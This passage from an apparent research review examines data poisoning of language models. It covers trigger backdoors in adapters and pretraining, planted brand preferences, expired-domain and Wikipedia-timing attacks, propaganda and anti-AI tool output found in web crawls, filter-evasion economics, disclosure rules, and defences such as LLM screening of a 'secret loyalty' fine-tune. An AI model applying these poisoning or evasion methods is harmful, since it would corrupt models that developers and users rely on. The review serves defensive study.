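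At the other extreme, Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, needed only about two dozen examples. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small add-on, called an adapter, while leaving the model's own weights unchanged. Lelle trained adapters to label messages as harmless or as attempts to hijack a chatbot, with a backdoor that made them label any message containing the trigger as harmless.

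In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the average attack success rate rose from 31% with 15 poisoned examples to 92% with 23. These figures cannot help decide between count and fraction, because Lelle always added the poison to the same 546 clean examples, which made 23 poisoned examples about 4% of the data every time. Training also went through the dataset five or six times, so with 23 poisoned examples the model trained on poison well over a hundred times.

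The study is more useful for showing how easily the threshold changes with model size, adapter size and trigger. With a 7-billion-parameter version of the model, the attack succeeded 58% of the time with five poisoned examples and almost always with 15. Since the clean data was the same, this supports the idea that larger models learn a backdoor from fewer examples. With the smaller model and 25 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded only 53% of the time with an adapter half the usual size, and 79% of the time with the usual adapter size and a longer trigger made of common words.

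The two studies differ by a factor of about 40 in the number of examples needed for 90% success, and part of the gap probably comes from the difficulty of the behaviour. Lelle's adapters had to change a one-word answer when the input contained a distinctive phrase. The agents in *SilentCall* had to distinguish one year from the different years in other conversations, and then write a whole extra command. No one has yet varied the difficulty of the behaviour while keeping the model and training method the same. Until someone does, the 250-document figure applies only to one simple backdoor, not to poisoning in general.

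### Planted beliefs, by count

In their comment study, Graf and colleagues also trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on web text from Dolma 3, at about 40 tokens per parameter. They mixed in short questions and answers that favoured one of two competitors, such as Boeing over Airbus. This poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. For each pair of competitors, they then used 20 questions absent from the training data to measure how often the model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped.

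Graf and colleagues compare their results by the percentage of poison in the training data. But the larger models trained on more text, so the same percentage meant more poison tokens. The next table adds approximate poison token counts, which are calculated from the model sizes and poison rates and are not in their paper. The shifts are percentage-point differences from a clean model of the same size.

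| Parameters | 0.001% poison | 0.01% poison | 0.1% poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 26,000 tokens: +3.0 | 260,000 tokens: +9.5 | 2.6 million tokens: +18.6 |
| 150 million | 60,000 tokens: +4.7 | 600,000 tokens: +16.0 | 6 million tokens: +20.1 |
| 260 million | 104,000 tokens: +6.5 | 1 million tokens: +15.1 | 10 million tokens: +19.6 |
| 709 million | 284,000 tokens: +11.1 | 2.8 million tokens: +17.6 | 28 million tokens: +20.7 |
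| 1.3 billion | 520,000 tokens: +11.2 | 5.2 million tokens: +18.7 | 52 million tokens: +19.0 |

In the first column, the shift rises from 3.0 to 11.2 points as the number of poison tokens increases twentyfold. If the fraction determined the shift, the shift would stay about the same down each column. It does in the last column, but probably because the effect had reached its ceiling of about 20 points.

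Runs with similar amounts of poison but different fractions allow a more direct comparison. The 65-million-parameter model shifted by 9.5 points with 260,000 poison tokens, and the 709-million-parameter model shifted by 11.1 points with 284,000, although its poison fraction was a tenth as high. The shifts agree less closely at around half a million poison tokens, where the 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points and the 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted by 11.2, again at a tenth of the fraction.

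The count therefore explains the results better than the fraction does, but not perfectly, and model size could again be part of the explanation. The fraction may also matter more for beliefs than for backdoors, because ordinary text rarely mentions a backdoor's trigger but often discusses Boeing and Airbus. A larger corpus contains more of that discussion, so the same number of poisoned documents makes up a smaller share of what the model learns from about the two companies. The weaker shift in the largest model is consistent with this, but one comparison can't establish it.

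These counts also measure tokens, not distinct documents. Each run drew its poison from 40 short questions and answers. If each had about 60 tokens, it would have appeared around 10 times in the run with the least poison and around 200 times in the 1.3-billion-parameter run at 0.001%. If the developer removed duplicates, fewer copies of an attacker's pages would remain.

Most of the effect disappeared when Graf and colleagues fine-tuned the models on example conversations. At 0.1% poison, the smallest model kept a shift of 7.4 points, about 40% of its earlier shift. The two largest models kept only 0.9 to 3.3 points across the three poison rates, and with so few test questions, some of that may be chance.

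The poison in the table looked like a chat, with labels for the user and the assistant, so a developer could easily filter it out. The team also tried 0.1% poison without labels. It shifted the 1.3-billion-parameter model by 18.2 points, almost as much as the labelled version, but fine-tuning removed the effect entirely.

This partly conflicts with the 2024 study, in which planted beliefs survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Both teams poisoned 0.1% of the training data and judged a model by which answer it gave a higher probability. They used different models and post-training data, and no experiment has yet shown which difference explains the conflict. The disagreement matters because most people use models only after post-training.

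### Conditions that no experiment has covered

The largest of these pretraining runs used 260 billion tokens. Li and colleagues trained their largest DCLM model on nearly ten times as many, and Dolma 3's mix has 23 times as many. In a training run on that whole mix, the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents would make up about 0.000007% of the text. The results so far do not suggest that the count stops mattering at such low fractions, but no one has tested fractions that low.

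Researchers have poisoned pretraining data to make models produce gibberish, switch languages, repeat their prompts and express simple preferences. They have also tried to make models comply with harmful requests, without clear success. A real attacker would probably prefer a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code or misuse its tools. *SilentCall* shows that an agent can learn such behaviour, but in that case the publisher controlled all of the fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues leave open whether behaviour of this kind would require more poisoned documents.

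They also did not put the 72 models through realistic post-training, and say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. Zhang, Rando and colleagues' gibberish backdoor did survive post-training, but their chatbots were small and their post-training was simple. It remains unknown whether 250 documents would leave a working backdoor in a large commercial chatbot.

None of these studies ran its poison through a filter before training on it. Graf and colleagues measured how often comments survive Dolma 3's filters, but they mixed the poison for their training runs directly into the data. Zhang, Rando and colleagues expected their planted beliefs and prompt-repeating examples to pass most filters because they are ordinary English. They thought a perplexity filter might catch the gibberish, but they did not test either prediction.

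This matters most for the best-known result, in which Souly and colleagues put 250 documents full of random gibberish straight into the training data. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removes nearly all poison of that type. Even without rewriting, an attacker would have to publish more than 250 pages. The closest available survival rate is for Nepenthes's nonsense pages, 2% of which got through the reproduction of DCLM's recipe. At that rate, an attacker would need to publish 12,500 pages for 250 to reach training if the developer used the whole corpus, or 25,000 if the developer used a random half of it. The Nepenthes pages imitate English more closely than random tokens do, so the real number could be much higher.

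## Poison found in real crawls and released corpora

Researchers worked out how outsiders could poison real training datasets before they found anyone doing it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two cheap methods and looked for signs that someone had already used one.

### Expired domains and Wikipedia edits

One method targets datasets published as lists of links, as captioned-image datasets often are. When a domain's registration lapses, anyone can buy it and serve different images to people who download the dataset later. Carlini and colleagues examined ten such datasets and found that the older ones were more exposed. In a 2010 collection of celebrity faces, 6.5% of the images were on expired domains, compared with 0.7% in LAION-400M, a large dataset from 2021. An attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of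 any one of the ten datasets for less than $60 a year.

The team bought several expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests they received, without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. In 60% of cases, the model gave the targeted image the wrong label they had chosen.

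The other method targets Wikipedia. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but datasets use periodic snapshots of the site, and a bad edit stays in a snapshot if it was live when the article was copied. Articles were copied on a predictable schedule, so an attacker could time edits to land just before. Carlini and colleagues estimated that 6.5% of well-timed edits would get into the English snapshot, and between 0.95% and 25.3% for other languages. They made no edits themselves. At 6.5%, getting 250 poisoned articles into a snapshot would take about 3,800 edits, though Wikipedia's bans and limits on rapid editing would probably make this difficult.

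The team looked for domains that had changed both owner and images, to find out whether anyone had bought domains to poison a dataset. In one dataset of 3.3 million images they found one match, which belonged to a domain reseller who answered every request with an advert. They found none in LAION-400M.

Six of the ten datasets now include a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes if the file changes, so downloaders can reject replaced images. This check also rejects many harmless images, because websites often resize or re-encode their pictures. In 2023, 2.9 million images from the 3.3-million-image dataset were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. The team told Wikipedia about the snapshot problem and suggested copying articles in random order or holding snapshots back until editors had checked them.

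Neither remedy does much for a corpus like FineWeb. Its makers release text rather than links, so the danger is that Common Crawl collects pages that are already poisoned. Carlini and colleagues point out that Common Crawl has no trusted earlier version of each page to compare with a new one.

### Tool output in Common Crawl

Since then, tools such as Poison Fountain and Nepenthes have produced real output that researchers can look for. Companies do not publish what their own crawlers store, so Zhang and colleagues searched Common Crawl for this output in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They collected 173 candidate web addresses from Reddit and narrowed them to eight that people had disclosed as serving generated text or code. They then downloaded and checked every page that Common Crawl had stored from those addresses.

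| Source, January to June 2026 | Captures | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain's feed | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes maze | 511 | 495 |
| A blogger's home-made tarpit | 179 | 55 |
| Five other addresses | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 704 | 564 |

The blogger's tarpit serves the same few pages at many addresses, so most crawl captures of it are duplicates. Poison Fountain generates a new document for every request.

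Five of the eight addresses had no output in the archive. One blocked AI crawlers, one returned only "too many requests" errors, one served ordinary blog posts, and one used scripts that Common Crawl does not run. The archive had no record of the fifth, the only independent Poison Fountain site in the group.

The total depends heavily on knowing which websites to check. Zhang and colleagues also checked two websites run by Iocaine's developer, which nobody had disclosed in the Reddit posts, and found 4,353 more documents, nearly eight times as many as in the table.

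The count of 14 Poison Fountain documents is probably too low as well. Website owners serve its output from their own addresses, and the search covered only the addresses people had disclosed. Zhang and colleagues considered searching for distinctive phrases to find the rest, but this proved unworkable because each error the annotators had confirmed appeared only once in 2,000 responses. The phrases that did recur were ones the tool had copied from real code and text.

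### The Nepenthes page in FineWeb

Zhang and colleagues searched FineWeb, whose data ended in June 2025, to see whether any tool output had reached a released corpus. Of the three sources with archived output, only the Nepenthes maze was in Common Crawl by then, with 53 pages captured across four crawls. The team searched the more than 443 million FineWeb documents from two of those crawls, which had captured 36 of the 53 pages.

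They found one maze page of Markov-generated nonsense. One sentence mentions both "the Red Sox against the Dutch" and the population of Las Vegas, but FineWeb's language filter scored the page as English with a confidence of 0.985. The page's timestamp matches the Common Crawl capture to the second, so there is little doubt about where it came from.

One page is also about what the filter tests predict. The team's reproduction of FineWeb's recipe kept 3.0% of the maze pages archived in 2026, and

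36 × 0.030 ≈ 1.1

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. If each page had an independent 3% chance of surviving, the search would have found no pages 33% of the time, one page 37% of the time, and two or more 29% of the time. One surviving page out of 36 is compatible with a true survival rate from about 0.1% to 15%. The result cannot confirm the 3% rate, though it rules out a reproduction that is far too strict or far too lenient.

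The reproduction of DCLM's recipe let through 5.9% of the archived pages, compared with 2.0% of the Nepenthes pages that the team had generated itself. At the higher rate, getting 250 such pages into a corpus would take about 4,200 pages instead of 12,500.

The FineWeb page is a confirmed case of text from an anti-AI tool in a released training corpus. 404 Media's *Developer creates infinite maze to trap AI crawlers in* quotes the Nepenthes website as recommending the tool to people who "just want to see these AI models burn". A single page of nonsense with no trigger is very unlikely to harm a model trained on it.

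### The Pravda network

A much larger suspected campaign involves the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin news websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a language model whose developers removed Russian propaganda sites from its training data, summarises the earlier investigations. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of the network's websites in February 2024, and later investigators counted over 3.6 million articles published that year. They inferred from the network's behaviour that it was mainly meant to reach AI models rather than human readers.

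Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports the best-known evidence of an effect. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that chatbots repeated the network's narratives in 33% of their responses. Despite the headline, this does not show that anyone poisoned training data. Many chatbots search the web before answering, and NewsGuard itself described the network as infiltrating the data that chatbots retrieve.

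Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran their own small audit in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* and found little evidence of deliberate manipulation. They think chatbots cite these websites when reliable sources have published little on a subject.

AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reports that a Reddit group with 46,000 followers once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to include the false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This does not by itself show that a training corpus was poisoned, because a search summary can repeat a false post within hours of publication, without any model having trained on it.

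Pages from the Pravda network have reached Common Crawl. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), counts 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in the archive by November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Nobody has yet shown how these articles affect a model trained on them. DFRLab tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, but the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles.

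DFRLab then tested whether the model had memorised older propaganda by giving it the opening of an article and checking whether it continued word for word. The model reproduced almost all of a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had stored that article at least 17 times in 2023. A recipe that deduplicates each snapshot separately, as FineWeb's does, could keep many of those copies.

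The model must have been trained on the article's text, but the test can't show whether the text came from Common Crawl, RT's own website or another site that had copied it. RT also writes for human readers, so the article is not evidence of a plan to influence models.

The same test failed for Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had stored nearly 10,000 pages from one of its websites. DFRLab takes this as a sign that archived pages are not always used in training. These pages may still have been used, because models can learn from text without being able to recite it. Most of the archived pages from Glassbridge, a Chinese network, were empty because scripts load their text.

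DFRLab found that Common Crawl holds a lot of propaganda and that one model memorised at least one propaganda article. These findings are narrower than its claim that training data "has already been compromised".

In an unreviewed blog post, *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains that he links to the Pravda network, and found nearly two million matches for 2024 alone. He also searched Nemotron, Nvidia's filtered dataset, and found 30 matches per million documents in its high-quality part and 2 per million in its low-quality part. If the matches were poison, the filter would have concentrated it in the high-quality part.

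But most of the matching documents are probably not poison. Brandizzi classes only about 2.68% of them as hardcore propaganda. His counts start in 2013, a decade before the English-language Pravda site began to grow, and two thirds of the documents are in Ukrainian or Slovak. *Pravda* is also a Slovak daily newspaper and *Ukrainska Pravda* a Ukrainian one, so the search may have picked up a lot of ordinary journalism, which a quality filter should favour. If the same 2.68% held for the 21,998 matches in Nemotron's high-quality part, about 590 would be hardcore propaganda.

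### State media and the behaviour of models

Governments also put far more text into training corpora through ordinary publishing. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched English FineWeb and its multilingual companion, FineWeb-2, for the websites of known state media. The search found 118 million articles, or 58 million after removing duplicates across the whole collection. The United States has the most English pages (15.7 million), followed by Russia (8.26 million).

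State media fell from 0.36% of pages in English FineWeb in 2013 to 0.19% in 2025. Over the same period, the share of those pages from outlets whose governments control the editorial line rose from 39% to 93%. These figures apply each outlet's 2025 classification to every year. The latest jump came mainly because independent broadcasters blocked crawlers, while most government-controlled outlets did not. This has the same effect as a filter that keeps little independent news.

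State media make up a much larger share of the pages in languages with little web text. They supply 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 and 7.8% of the Belarusian ones. In both languages, more than half of these state-media pages come from controlled outlets. There would be less text to counter a planted belief in these languages than in English.

Research on state media also provides the best evidence linking text in open corpora to a model's behaviour. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found text scripted by China's Publicity Department in open multilingual training sets, and showed that commercial models could complete its characteristic phrases. When they asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English, the answers about China's leaders and institutions were more positive in Chinese. Messing, one of the researchers,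 later found that newer models completed the phrases more often than the older ones had.

Differences between languages could have other causes, since Chinese and English texts differ in many ways besides state control. A training experiment gives stronger evidence. According to Li, Haider and colleagues, Waight's team continued training models on the state-coordinated text, which made the models more favourable towards the Chinese government.

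*Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the researchers suspect the bias is a by-product of how developers train models. It does not amount to an attack, but the researchers worry that governments might exploit it deliberately in future. The findings show that text from a government can influence a model through the open web, but the amount involved is far larger than a few hundred planted pages.

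### What searches of real corpora can miss

These searches mostly find poison that someone has already made public. Zhang and colleagues started from addresses that people had posted on Reddit, and all three sources with archived output belonged to the tools' own developers. DFRLab started from a known list of propaganda websites. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) describes software that makes FineWeb easier to search, but the searcher still needs to know what to look for. An attacker who used a secret trigger and ordinary-looking pages would leave no known address or phrase to search for. The lack of confirmed backdoors in open corpora is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

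The tools that researchers have found also provide little evidence about attackers who use published filters. Nothing suggests that the developers of Nepenthes and Iocaine tuned the tools' output to FineWeb's rules, and no one has identified pages in a real crawl that were tuned to a published filter.

Outsiders cannot search the corpora of most large AI companies, but they can sometimes see what a company's crawler collects. 404 Media's *OpenAI training bot crawls world's lamest content farm 3 million times* reports that OpenAI's crawler requested more than 3 million pages from a site of interlinked, nearly worthless pages. The site's owner could count the requests in his logs but could not tell whether OpenAI trained on any of the pages.

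Even in an open corpus, finding a poisoned page does not show that it changed a model. Researchers could test this by training two models on data that is identical except for that page, but nobody has done this with the tool output found in Common Crawl. The number of Poison Fountain documents also can't be compared directly with the 250 in Souly and colleagues' experiments, because the mistakes in Poison Fountain's documents are unrelated and do not train a model towards one shared behaviour.

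## Publishing or withholding a recipe, and defences that do not depend on secrecy

Zhang and colleagues could find a Nepenthes page in FineWeb because Hugging Face had published the corpus, but an attacker can use the same release to prepare pages that will pass FineWeb's filters. A project can decide separately whether to publish each of the final corpus, the code, the classifier weights, the cut-off and the list of sources, and the parts most useful to auditors are not always the most useful to attackers.

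### What each part gives away

Auditors need the final corpus most. They can search it for a known propaganda site or a suspicious phrase, or remove some pages and train a second model to see what changes. An attacker cannot alter the published copy but can learn from it. Common Crawl is also public, so anyone can compare its pages with those in the corpus and get billions of examples of what the filters keep and reject. An attacker could use these examples to train an imitation of the filters, even if the makers never released the original filters. DCLM and Dolma 3 make this easier by publishing a score or a quality tier for each document.

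The web addresses in a corpus may be more useful to an attacker than the text. When Graf and colleagues tested comments, whether a comment survived filtering depended mostly on the page around it, so an attacker would want to know which sites have passed before. A project could omit the addresses, but this would also hamper investigators. For example, the researchers who counted state media in FineWeb started from a list of websites.

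An attacker can learn from the code which rules a page has to satisfy, though ordinary prose satisfies most of them anyway. Researchers gain more, because they need the code to test a whole recipe. Zhang and colleagues worked from published recipes, and their version of DCLM's still seems to have been stricter than the original. If they had needed to guess the steps, the survival rates they reported would have meant very little.

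The classifier weights are probably the most useful part for an attacker, who can use them to test drafts in private. But withholding them protects little if the project names its training examples, because other people can train a close copy. Researchers would also lose a lot without the weights, which Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz needed to measure how much a Wikipedia style raises a page's FineWeb-Edu score.

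Withholding only the cut-off would hurt researchers more than attackers. Researchers need the cut-off to calculate a survival rate, but an attacker can aim for a high score without knowing it. If the corpus and the weights are public, anyone can work out the cut-off by scoring the corpus and finding the lowest score.

The more detailed a list of sources is, the more it helps both attackers and outsiders checking the corpus. Naming Common Crawl tells an attacker little beyond the snapshot dates, because it covers a large part of the web. A list of individual websites is more useful to someone looking for places to post, especially in a language with little web text, where Graf and colleagues think poison could more easily make up a large share of the text available. The same list lets an outsider see immediately whether a propaganda site supplied training text.

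### Reasons to keep a recipe private

An attacker who cannot see a filter will have more pages rejected by it. Suppose the attacker needs 250 poisoned documents in a corpus, and that, to use invented rates, half of the attacker's pages would pass a public filter but only a tenth would pass a private one. Secrecy then raises the number of pages the attacker must publish from 500 to 2,500. That would matter to someone who posts comments on other people's sites by hand, but hardly to someone whose own website generates pages automatically.

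Graf and colleagues warn that attackers could use the "wealth of information" about open-data models, including their exact sources and curation tools, to get past the filters. They add that nobody has yet analysed how large this advantage is. Their own attempt to revise comments to get past Dolma 3's filters brought no significant gain. They propose changes to recipes and websites rather than secrecy, and they published the code for their own analysis.

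A private recipe is also easier to change without warning, which matters because Zhang, Rando and colleagues find it plausible that a dedicated attacker could get around any fixed list of filters. An attacker who had learned to pass a company's old filter might not notice that the company had replaced it. An open project can update its filter too, but attackers can download the new version, and other developers may keep using the old one.

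xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gives a commercial reason for secrecy. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company told a court that training datasets and their use are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public". It later argued that California's disclosure law would "eviscerate" the protection of trade secrets, as Bloomberg Law's *xAI Moves to Block California Law Over AI Training Data Sharing* (2026) reports. Commercial secrecy may keep attackers out as a side effect. But a company that hides its data from competitors has not necessarily checked how its filters handle poison.

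### Reasons to publish it

Most of what researchers know about how well poisoned text survives filtering comes from open projects. All three 2026 studies that measured survival ran text through public filters. Outsiders cannot repeat those tests on a company's private recipe or search the company's data.

Keeping a filter private protects less if it favours the same kind of text as public filters. An attacker can then practise getting poisoned text past the public filters and may do fairly well against the private one, while auditors still can't examine it.

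Outsiders can also find flaws that the makers missed. Zhang and colleagues discovered that DCLM's classifier, used alone, rates most of Iocaine's word strings above the cut-off. Graf and colleagues pointed out that current recipes mostly judge whole documents without separating an article from its readers' comments. A company's recipe may have the same weaknesses without anyone there having checked. Zhang, Rando and colleagues defend their research on attacks by arguing that "identifying vulnerabilities is essential for addressing them". The same is true of filters, provided that somebody fixes the flaws and other developers adopt the fix.

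The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation, argues in its brief against xAI that large technology companies "gatekeep information" about how they build their systems, and that disclosure laws can help people make informed decisions as consumers and citizens (summarised in *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). This argument is about public knowledge in general rather than poisoning, so it more clearly supports publishing a description of the data than publishing a classifier.

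### What developers have to disclose by law

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers who sell or release general-purpose AI models there to publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models are not exempt. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form developers must fill in.

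A developer must describe the data it scraped, the crawlers it used and the period of collection. It must also list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content scraped. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or the top 1,000 domains. Developers report the total amount of data only in very broad ranges and do not have to give the exact mix.

The form's section on data processing covers copyright and the removal of illegal content, but not quality filters. The European Commission left filters out on purpose to keep confidential "the precise manner in which providers curate the data", so a developer need not reveal its classifiers or cut-offs.

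The summary could still help an attacker indirectly. Developers have to name the large public datasets they used, so a company that trained on FineWeb would presumably have to say so, and FineWeb's recipe is public. The list of domains covers only sites whose content went into training, so an attacker could infer that at least some pages on those sites had passed the developer's filters. That might help the attacker choose where to post comments.

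Few developers had complied by early 2026. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes an exhaustive search that found only five summaries by 12 January, none from a major developer. Developers faced no penalty at that time because the EU's AI Office could not enforce the rule until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before the rule took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

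The California law AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that addresses twelve topics, according to the court ruling quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) lists some of these topics: where the data came from, when the developer collected it, whether collection continues, and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information. Developers must also say whether they cleaned or processed the data, and for what purpose. A developer could presumably answer that it filtered web pages for quality, without naming the filter.

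xAI failed to stop the law in March 2026. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* (2026), a law firm's commentary, stresses that the judge only refused emergency relief and did not decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI has appealed, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), from an advocacy group that supports the law, expected an opinion later in the year. The same group reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are already working to comply. The appeal matters for other disclosure laws too, since Lawfare expects it to influence how courts judge them. But whichever side wins, attackers will learn little about private filters, because neither California nor the EU requires developers to publish them.

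### Delayed release, private checks and random cut-offs

A project could compromise between full publication and full secrecy. No published experiment appears to have tested the following options against poisoned web pages, so the case for each rests on reasoning.

One compromise is to publish a recipe only after its makers have finished using it. This protects their own corpus, as DCLM's timing did, but not the corpora of developers who later apply the recipe to newer pages. Outside researchers also have to wait longer to find its flaws. A company that replaced its filter every year could publish the old one fairly safely, but only if the new one differed enough that practising on the old one did not help attackers.

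A project could also publish most of its recipe and add a private check at the end, but the check has to be good at removing poison, because secrecy alone may not help. In the earlier example, 500 poisoned pages survived in a corpus of 4 trillion tokens, and a model trained on 2 trillion of those tokens was exposed to 250 of the pages. Suppose the private check is a second quality classifier that removes half of the ordinary text but only a fifth of the poisoned pages, because the attacker wrote them well. The corpus then has 400 poisoned pages in 2 trillion tokens, and the model is trained on all 400 instead of 250. If the check removed 90% of the poison and 10% of the ordinary text, the model would be trained on about 28 poisoned pages.

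Adding randomness to the filter also gives little protection. If a developer discards a random half of the pages, poison and ordinary text survive at the same rate, so a model with a fixed token budget sees as much poison as before. Varying the cut-off at random makes the attack only a little harder. In the invented example of a 300-item page, the cut-off was −0.5 and the attacker had to add 129 items. If the cut-off could fall anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5, the attacker could be sure of passing by adding about 300.

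This hurts the developer too. DCLM reports worse benchmark scores with cut-offs looser than the top 10%, so a developer who sometimes used a looser one would often train on worse text.

Companies could produce useful evidence without publishing their recipes. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that developers insert harmless backdoors into large training runs at several poisoning rates and see which ones persist. If a company first ran the documents containing the backdoors through its private filters, it could also report how many got through. Outsiders would have to trust the company's account, but they would learn something about a full-scale system that no academic team can afford to reproduce.

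### Judging pages by their source

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a defence should still work when the attacker knows about it. An attacker can easily change a page's wording, but changing its source or age is harder.

Graf and colleagues propose flagging or marking down pages where anyone can post without an account. By their counts, dropping every such page would remove about 0.8% of the crawl, which is little for a recipe that already discards most of the web. An attacker who knew the rule would have to register accounts, which takes more effort, or set up a website, which the rule would not cover.

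Blocklists of particular sites are less robust. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers watch online communities for disclosed addresses, since Reddit users had mentioned all three sources whose output the team counted in Common Crawl. But Reddit users had not mentioned the two sites run by Iocaine's developer, so a blocklist of disclosed addresses would have caught only about 11% of the tool-generated documents that the team found. A blocklist would work better against a stable network of known sites such as Pravda, though Pravda's operators could register new domains.

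A developer could instead trust only sites with a long record, since nobody can give a new website ten years of history. But an attacker can buy an expired domain with such a history, as Carlini and colleagues did in their study of image datasets, so the developer would also have to notice when a site changes owner. This rule would hurt newer and smaller sites most. Zhang, Rando and colleagues warn that broad filtering rules can have unintended effects, such as removing the experiences of marginalised groups.

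Websites could also prevent some of the poison from appearing. Graf and colleagues recommend that they require accounts, limit how fast people can post, and use moderation tools that detect repetitive comments. WordPress, which many blogs use, runs about 79% of the pages that accept comments without an account. If its default settings were stricter, most attackers who rely on open comment forms would have far fewer places to post.

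### Comments and earlier snapshots

Developers could also treat comments differently during text extraction. Graf and colleagues suggest either removing them before filtering or putting them through a separate filter, for example one based on quality or age, but have not tested either option. If an extractor removed 90% of planted comments, an attacker would have to plant about 63,000 instead of about 6,300 for 250 to reach the corpus. Automated posting might still achieve that, but site owners and spam filters would have many more chances to detect it.

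A rule that removed all comments would discard genuine discussion along with the poison. Readers often correct articles or answer each other's questions in comments, and DCLM's classifier was trained partly on Reddit posts as examples of good text. A separate filter for comments would keep more of this material, but an attacker could try to write comments that passed it.

Common Crawl stores many pages repeatedly, so snapshots of the same page can be compared. If an article has stayed the same for five years and a new paragraph appears among its comments, a program can find the addition without analysing its meaning. Graf and colleagues propose treating pages with new comments as riskier. A developer could then remove the new text, use an older copy of the page, or wait for the next snapshot to see whether the site's owner deletes the text.

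An attacker who knows about this check can post a comment early, so that it appears in both of the snapshots a developer later compares and does not look new. The check still forces the attacker to plan further ahead and gives moderators more time to find the comment. It cannot detect a page that was poisoned from the start, because there is no clean version to compare it with. It would also flag many honest changes, particularly on news sites and active forums, so its value depends on what the developer does with the flagged pages.

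These proposals are easier to test than most defences. Graf and colleagues already have a method for planting comments in stored pages, and they could rerun it with a modified extractor and compare the results. Nobody has yet published such a comparison.

### Checking whether the text is right

Public recipes mostly check the form of a document, so Zhang and colleagues recommend checking its content as well. This means verifying the factual claims in prose, and verifying that code behaves as it should and uses functions that exist. An attacker gains little from knowing about a reliable check of this kind, because false claims would still fail it.

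Simple checks do not work well on Poison Fountain's code, 99.7% of which is syntactically valid. Only 3.0% of it imports something that could not be found, compared with 10.0% of the code in The Stack, a large corpus of real programs, so a filter based on missing imports would remove a larger share of the genuine code. References to functions that do not exist in Python's standard library are about equally common in both. Most of the faults are in the logic, and catching them usually requires knowing what the code is meant to do.

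Language models did not match human judgement on this task. Zhang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as their human annotators and measured the models' agreement with them using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models scored between 0.16 and 0.57, while the three annotators scored 0.92 among themselves on a related measure. The researchers used only the human labels, but people cannot check billions of documents by hand.

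Even a perfect correctness check would miss many kinds of poison. The poisoned text that trains a model to switch to German can be accurate in both languages. Graf and colleagues used comparisons of Boeing and Airbus that are partly matters of opinion, so a fact-checker might find nothing definite to reject. Correctness checks are most promising against planted false facts and broken code, where the error itself causes the harm.

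### Screening documents with a language model

A language model can also check training data for signs of malice instead of errors. Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested this in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, using fine-tuning data that trained a chatbot to encourage extreme actions in favour of one politician. They combined roughly the same amount of poison with increasing amounts of ordinary conversation to make three mixes, and the planted behaviour took hold with all three. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated 100 randomly chosen conversations from each mix on a scale of 1 to 5 for how concerning they were.

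Precision, the share of conversations rated 5 that were actually poisoned, fell from 71% to 33% as the poison became rarer.

| Poisoned share of the data | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Precision | Precision expected from the formula below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% | 74% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 57% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 39% |

These samples are too small to establish on their own that precision fell. With five out of seven, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 96%, and with one out of three, from about 1% to 91%. But there is good reason to expect a fall, because there are fewer poisoned conversations for the same monitor to catch, while the number of ordinary ones it flags by mistake should stay about the same. Each sample contained two false alarms.

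Let *p* be the poisoned share of the data, *t* the share of poisoned documents that the monitor flags, and *f* the share of ordinary documents that it flags by mistake. Then

precision = *p*·*t* / (*p*·*t* + (1 − *p*)·*f*)

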